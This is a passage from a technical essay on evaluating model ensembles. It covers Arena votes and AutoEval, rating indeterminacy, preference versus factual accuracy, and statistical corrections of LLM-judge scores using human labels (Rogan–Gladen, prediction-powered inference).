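| Pearson correlation, which compares scores | 0.999 | −1 |
| Spearman correlation, which compares ranks | 0.95 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.87 | −1 |

The seven weaker systems are so far apart that they largely determine the correlation. But researchers who build ensembles from the best available models usually need to compare systems like the top three.

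LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, compared MT-Bench with human votes on 20 leading models. The Spearman correlation was 0.91, but agreement was only 26.1% when the comparison took account of confidence intervals. MT-Bench could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs, so it was mostly too imprecise to rank these models. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that judges using a single reference model ranked systems well only within certain ranges of ability, even when their overall correlation was high.

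AutoEval provides a stronger test. Arena added it to its leaderboards in July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted. It takes real prompts and answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses a reward model to estimate how people would vote. Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models released later. The rank correlation with live votes was above 0.98.

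That figure alone would not guarantee the right order at the top. With 40 systems, a ranking that reversed the top eight would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Arena's results for pairs of models are more informative. AutoEval picked the right winner more than 90% of the time when the models were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 apart. On a standard Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes, so AutoEval can detect small differences in popularity.

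Models within 5 points of each other were too close for the live votes to separate. A 5-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.7%, and detecting it with 80% probability in a direct comparison would take about 38,000 votes, even without ties. AutoEval and the votes may therefore rank such pairs differently without either being wrong.

Arena's test used newly released models. An ensemble's answers may differ more from AutoEval's training data than those models' answers did, especially if a synthesis model combines several styles. The ensemble's builders would therefore need some human votes to check AutoEval's score. If the ensemble used AutoEval's reward model to select its answers, selection–evaluation overlap would also make the score less reliable.

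### Items with several defensible ratings

Comparing a judge with human raters usually assumes that each item has one correct rating. But raters may find several ratings reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If the form allows only one choice, raters have to pick one of these, and human raters and judges may pick differently.

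Suppose people rate 100 outputs as toxic or not toxic. They consider 50 clearly harmless and 20 clearly toxic, and would accept either rating for the other 30. When forced to choose, they call those 30 "not toxic". A company wants to block all 50 outputs that people could reasonably call toxic, which are the 20 clearly toxic ones and the 30 that could go either way.

| Judge | How it treats the 30 borderline outputs | Errors on the 70 clear outputs | Agreement when forced to choose | Correct blocking decisions |
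|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts either rating, says "toxic" if forced | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| B | Accepts only "not toxic" | 15 | 85% | 55% |

Standard validation would choose judge B, even though judge A interprets the outputs exactly as people do and differs from them only in how it breaks ties between acceptable ratings.

Guerdan and colleagues examined this effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. Validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by their method, which lets raters mark every rating they find reasonable. For the fluency of summaries, one standard agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

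The judges also differed widely in how they handled ambiguity. When a judge had to choose one fluency rating for a summary and chose the negative one, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

Guerdan and colleagues had no data on which ratings people would have accepted, so they simulated this by assuming various tendencies for people, within the range they had measured for the judges. The experiment therefore shows that forced choice can lead to picking a bad judge, but not how often it does in practice.

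The remedies take fairly little effort. Researchers can add a "maybe" option, or a tie when raters compare two answers, and explain when to use it. If they already have forced-choice ratings, they can ask people to mark all reasonable ratings for a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as collecting full ratings for every item.

Human raters who find both an ensemble's answer and its baseline's acceptable might pick the shorter one, while the automated judge picks the longer one. The judge's low agreement with people would then reflect how each breaks ties rather than a disagreement about quality. Allowing both to rate the answers as equally good would distinguish tie-breaking from disagreement about quality.

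### What Arena's votes measure

Arena's votes come from real users with real questions, so they are better evidence of general appeal than a few hundred ratings from hired annotators. But a developer can raise a model's Arena score without making the model more accurate.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that large developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena's leaderboard and publish only the best result, and that these developers also received more data from the site. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also disputed a claim that testing many versions could add more than 100 points to a score, because the number came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

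Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each. Each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 scores lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring version would therefore look about 14 points better than it is. Arena's own estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points. This bias, known as the winner's curse, fades as new votes arrive. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

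New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from real differences in popularity. If the popularity of the 50 versions has a standard deviation of 20 points, the chosen version will be over 40 points above the average. Arena regards this as useful because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters, but the versions might differ mainly in tone or formatting.

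After testing Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the version it had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard separately. Users of the public version could not assume that the first score applied to it.

The critics also reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by up to 112%. As Arena pointed out, that experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a model judge, with no human votes. The result is evidence that developers can train for a model judge's preferences, but it doesn't show how much Arena's voters would have preferred the resulting model.

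### Preference and accuracy

Remeli and Hardt tested whether pairwise verdicts can identify the most accurate models. They used five benchmarks with known answers and turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Each judge compared pairs of answers without seeing the key, and a Bradley–Terry model converted its verdicts into a ranking. The table shows Kendall's tau between this ranking and the ranking by accuracy for four of the judges.

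| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | o3 | Phi-4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

On the first four benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b put only 6% to 9% of pairs in the wrong order. Correcting for style and for preference towards related models changed the rankings little. On SimpleQA, which was harder, the judge with the best ranking, o3, could answer 59% of the questions itself, while the other three judges could answer fewer than 10%.

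Even a weak judge can be useful if it compares answers. When gpt-oss-20b graded SimpleQA answers one at a time, it put 38% of pairs in the wrong order, but only about 20% when it compared two answers. Phi-4's grades gave a tau of −0.48, worse than a random ranking. When models declined to answer, Phi-4 marked 77% of those responses as incorrect, which penalised cautious models even though the benchmark's accuracy measure ignored such responses.

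These results are good evidence that pairwise verdicts can track accuracy, but the conditions were favourable. The judge had to choose the answer it was more confident was correct, not the one it preferred. Remeli and Hardt also removed models until any two differed in accuracy by at least one percentage point, although restoring the removed models on GSM8K lowered tau only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82.

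Human votes on ordinary questions follow accuracy much less closely. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Automated search agents checked more than two million claims from real conversations and estimated the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. Models people preferred tended to be slightly more factual, but the relationship was weak, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

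The two findings are compatible. On SimpleQA, models that were right 4% of the time competed with models that were right 54% of the time, and every question had a definite answer. Arena's users judge long answers whose claims are mostly true, and often cannot tell which claims are false. Arena's accuracy scores are also limited because they come from automated checks and cover only claims that a web search can settle.

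### Three meanings of a better answer

"Better" can mean that people prefer the answer, that experts endorse it, or that it is correct. People's preferences reflect clarity and usefulness, but readers can miss errors. Experts notice more of them, and may also reject an answer with no false statements, such as medical advice that buries a dose limit under minor side effects. Correctness is easiest to define when there is an answer key or a test, but a correct answer may be too brief or too technical to help.

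An ensemble can greatly reduce errors and gain almost nothing in votes. Suppose three models are each right on 80% of questions and make independent errors. A majority vote is right on about 90%. If the ensemble's answers look just like the baseline's, and users notice a factual error in a quarter of the comparisons where only one answer is correct, the ensemble's win rate is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.5125.

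Halving the number of errors adds just over one percentage point. If users slightly preferred the baseline's style, the more accurate ensemble could lose.

Synthesis can have the opposite effect by combining claims from several answers. In Arena's data, an average answer makes five checkable claims. The table compares such an answer with a synthesis that makes ten, assuming that 87% of claims in each are true and that errors are independent.

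| Measure | Single answer | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 10 |
| True claims | 4.35 | 8.70 |
| False claims | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Share of claims that are true | 87% | 87% |
| Chance of no false claims | 50% | 25% |

Suppose a synthesis makes twice as many claims as one of the candidate answers, and the same share of them are true. Readers might prefer the synthesis because it covers more. A measure based on the share of true claims, like Arena's, would rate the two equally, but a lawyer who has to correct every false statement would have twice as much work with the synthesis. A good synthesis model might, however, remove false claims that the candidates disagree about, so researchers should count true and false claims separately instead of assuming that either number will improve.

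Experts and ordinary readers can also disagree about the same text. In the translation experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, only someone who could read the Chinese original would have noticed the mistranslation about an item not being in stock. An ensemble that selects for fluency could therefore please readers while its translations become less faithful.

Combining the measures into one score requires deciding how much each counts. Suppose an ensemble wins 60% of preference votes against its baseline but only 40% of comparisons on factual accuracy. Arena's ranking gives accuracy a default weight of 25%, which would produce a combined win rate of 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. With a weight of 50%, the two systems would tie, and with any higher weight the baseline would win. A creative writing service and a legal research service could reasonably choose different systems based on the same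 data.

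## How far human labels can correct a judge

Once researchers decide which kind of quality matters, they can have people label a small sample of answers and use those labels to correct the judge's score on the rest. The correction can remove the judge's average bias, but it also adds uncertainty. With a poor judge, the corrected score can be less precise than the human labels alone.

### Correcting for known error rates

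Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid answers but rejects only 25% of invalid ones. If 60% of a system's answers are valid, the judge accepts

0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 87.6%

of them. A system with 70% valid answers would score only 2.1 points higher.

Researchers who know the two error rates can work backwards. Let p be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, a the share of valid answers it accepts, and r the share of invalid answers it rejects. Then

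true validity rate = (p + r − 1)/(a + r − 1).

In the example, this is 0.126/0.21 = 0.60. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to validity. Dividing by 0.21 makes sampling error in p about 4.8 times larger. With 1,000 judged answers, the standard error grows from 1.0 to 5.0 percentage points, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. If researchers estimate those rates from 200 human-labelled answers, 120 valid and 80 invalid, the standard error grows to about 12 points. If the 200 answers were a random sample, researchers could estimate the validity rate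 from those labels alone with a standard error of 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge with human labels gives a more precise estimate than using the labels alone. If half of a system's answers are valid and the judge is equally accurate on valid and invalid answers, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

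### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The rates in the example are close to the bounds that *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports for judges of programming feedback. In that study, 14 models explained the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

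Overall accuracy would hide this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge, but rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback, the highest. Its J is therefore 0.37, and correcting its score would multiply the sampling error by 2.7, compared with 4.8 for the judge in the example. This makes it the better judge for this purpose, although it made more mistakes overall.

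Combining the judges helped, but a majority vote still rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto's estimate of the validity rate was off by at most 2.8 percentage points across the six labelled models, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. They needed the human labels to choose the threshold of four. No threshold could have caught all the invalid feedback, because the 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of it.

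Their other remedy is a regression that estimates the validity rate of each model's feedback and both error rates of each judge. It fits these 42 numbers to the 196 acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. After training on labels for five models, it predicted the sixth model's validity rate with an error of 1.2 points, averaged over the choice of sixth model. Without labels, the error was 15.8 points.

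The improvement over simpler methods is modest. Four of the six labelled models had validity rates between 92.8% and 93.5%, so using the average of the other five models to predict each model's rate would have given a mean error of only 2.3 points. The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model it assesses.

### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, corrects a judge's average score without requiring separate error rates. The researcher takes the judge's average score on many items, then adds the average of the human score minus the judge score on a few items that humans have also labelled. If the labelled items are a random sample, the result is unbiased, however biased the judge is.

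Suppose a judge compares an ensemble with its baseline on 5,000 prompts, and the ensemble's win rate is 0.62. On another 200 prompts, both the judge and a person choose a winner. They disagree on 68 of these, or 34%. The judge picks the ensemble in 39 of the disagreements, and the person picks it in the other 29. The average human-minus-judge difference is (29 − 39)/200 = −0.05, so the corrected win rate is 0.57.

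The 34% is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 disagreed with 31.7% of human preferences in a set of about 55,000 comparisons.

Each human-minus-judge difference is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is 0.34 − 0.05² = 0.3375. The standard error of the corrected win rate is therefore

√(0.62 × 0.38/5,000 + 0.3375/200) = 0.042.

The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43/200) = 0.035. Adding 5,000 judge verdicts makes the estimate less precise, because the differences between the judge's verdicts and the human labels vary more than the human labels do. The judge would improve precision here only if it disagreed with people on fewer than about 24% of prompts.

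A weighted version avoids this loss:

estimate = human mean + w·(judge mean on the 5,000 − judge mean on the 200).

The human mean comes from the 200 labelled prompts. Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. Suppose the ensemble happened to do a little worse than usual on the labelled prompts, with a win rate of 0.55 according to people and 0.60 according to the judge. The judge's higher score on the other 5,000 prompts suggests that 0.55 is too low, and w determines how far to raise it. The best value of w depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. In this example it is 0.29, which gives an estimate of 0.556.

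With that weight, the standard error is 0.0335, slightly lower than the 0.035 from labels alone. The judge's 5,000 verdicts add as much information as about 19 more human labels would.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for the share of human labels a judge can save. With many judge scores, this share is about the square of the correlation between the judge scores and the human scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.30, so the judge saves about 9% of the labels.

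When people and a metric score each answer separately, the relevant correlation is between the human score difference and the metric score difference for the two systems on the same input. In six sets of translation data, Gao and colleagues found that testing the systems on different inputs would have raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Evaluators should therefore collect labels for the ensemble and its baseline on the same prompts.

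Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples and yes-or-no labels, the weighted method is more precise than the unweighted one, which is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. They also tested all three on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with weighting, 0.35 to 0.44 without it, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The usual formula gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 from the human labels alone, so there is no sign that using judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

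Gao and colleagues found in simulations that, with few labels, the standard test for the weighted method could too often detect a difference between equally good systems. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each prompt's score differences, was more reliable.

### The limit on saved labels

A better method of correction cannot make up for a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that predicts whether the human label for each of a system's answers is pass or fail. They proved that if the judge matches the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system passes, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. This holds for any unbiased estimate and any number of judge verdicts.

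Suppose a system fails on 10 of 100 answers and the judge makes 10 mistakes. Each mistake is either a missed failure or a rejected good answer. However the mistakes are divided between the two, no more than half of the failures the judge reports are real. The table shows three such judges, each of which agrees with the human labels on 90% of the answers.

| The judge's 10 mistakes | Failures reported | Real failures among them | What 200 human labels are worth |
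|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 good answers | 20 | 10 | 360 labels |
| Rejects 5 good answers, accepts 5 bad ones | 10 | 5 | 249 labels |
| Accepts 10 bad answers | 0 | 0 | 200 labels |

The last column is 200/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Under the theorem's conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Agreement alone is a poor guide to how many labels a judge saves, since the judge in the last row agrees with people 90% of the time and saves none.

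The theorem assumes that the labelled items are a random sample and that the estimate uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts. It also applies only when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, and Dorner and colleagues point out that judging can be much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, prediction-powered inference can increase the effective number of labels by up to a factor of four, rather than two. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the increase exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

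A win rate near 0.5 usually falls outside the theorem, because most judges agree with people more than half the time. The formula with ρ² still applies, though. If the true win rate is 0.5 and the judge's errors are balanced, 80% agreement makes each human label worth 1.56 labels used without the judge, and about 85% agreement makes it worth two. At about 85% agreement, the Rogan–Gladen correction also only just matches human labels alone.

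Dorner and colleagues also describe a case that is especially unfavourable for ensembles. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other systems against its own answers. Two ensembles answer those same questions correctly, plus another 5% of the set for the first and another 10% for the second. The judge marks these additional correct answers as wrong and all other answers as right, so it gives the first ensemble 95% and the second 90%, although the second is more accurate. Human labels can correct the scores, but using the judge alongside them reduces the number of labels needed by at most a ninth.

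Later work tries to save more labels by using information about the items. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, so that researchers can set aside its less reliable verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. Grouping may not help much, though. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects, using GPT-4 to judge two stronger models did not double the value of the labels in any subject.

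The theorem concerns unbiased estimates. Han and Kim used raw verdicts, so their finding that two low-cost judges often needed fewer verdicts than human votes does not conflict with it.

### Why an ensemble needs its own labels

With the Rogan–Gladen formula, evaluators can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system, which saves on expensive human labels. This works if the error rates stay the same across systems, even when one system gives more valid answers than another. The correction in prediction-powered inference can't be reused this way because it depends on the share of valid answers. With the judge from the first example, the correction is −27.6 points for a system with 60% valid answers but −11.8 points for one with 80%. Applying the first system's correction to the second would give an estimate of 64.2% instead of 80%.

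But an ensemble may also change the error rates. Suppose a synthesis model writes so smoothly that the judge rejects only 20% of its invalid answers, instead of 25%. If 60% of the answers are valid, the judge accepts 89.6%, and the formula with the old rates gives

(0.896 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 69.5%.

After correction, the ensemble appears 9.5 points better than a single model with the same validity rate. The raw scores differed by only 2 points, so the correction made the comparison worse.

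Using the same judge to select and evaluate answers can push the corrected estimate above 100%. If the judge picks an answer it accepts from three independent candidates whenever there is one, and later gives the same verdicts, it accepts the ensemble's answer 99.8% of the time. The correction formula then gives an estimate of 118% valid answers, when the true figure is about 66%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure with real models. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

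| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing error rates between models gave the wrong model a large and apparently certain lead. Using separate labels for each model with the weighted method put the right model ahead, but the interval still did not include the true lead of 4.8 points. This may be because the labelled questions were not representative of the rest.

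Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, both with intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero does not justify using the same rates for every system. On the mathematics questions, the interval included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma a significant deficit of 8.9 points even though the models were almost equally accurate.

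A judge's error rates may also differ between pairs of systems in preference comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini had a J of 0.43 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.14 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure rests on about 49 labels, so the difference could be due to chance.

To correct a win rate, researchers need human verdicts on a random sample of direct comparisons between the ensemble and its baseline. To correct validity rates, they need labelled answers from both systems. They should label the ensemble's final answers rather than the candidate answers, because selection or synthesis can change error rates. A new version of the ensemble needs new labels for the same reason.

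### What labels cannot remove

Human labels from the right comparisons can correct for position bias, self-preference and selection–evaluation overlap on average, even if researchers don't know which of these affected the judge. But they cannot fix an unfair comparison, such as one where the ensemble used far more computation than its baseline. In that case, even a perfectly corrected win rate would not show that mixing models helped.

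A correction also applies only to the kinds of items that people labelled, so labels on short English answers may not correct the judge's errors on long answers or in Korean. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence to match human preferences, and warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. Removing the judge's average bias does not make its individual verdicts reliable, even within a well-sampled population, so an ensemble that uses the judge to select answers will still make the same mistakes.

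Noise in the human labels limits what a correction can recover. If voters' random mistakes pull the human win rate towards 0.5, the corrected win rate will also move towards 0.5. Forced choices cause a related problem under rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating is reasonable, because the correction will reproduce people's tie-breaking habits.

The most serious limitation is that people may be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose 60% of a system's legal answers are correct, and the labellers recognise every correct answer but notice only half of the wrong ones, so they mark 80% as correct. With enough labels, either correction method will give 80% with a very narrow interval, because both treat the human labels as the truth. Even if the judge's score had been the correct 60%, the correction would move it to 80%. Only a better standard, such as lawyers who check each answer against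 the relevant law, could reveal the error.
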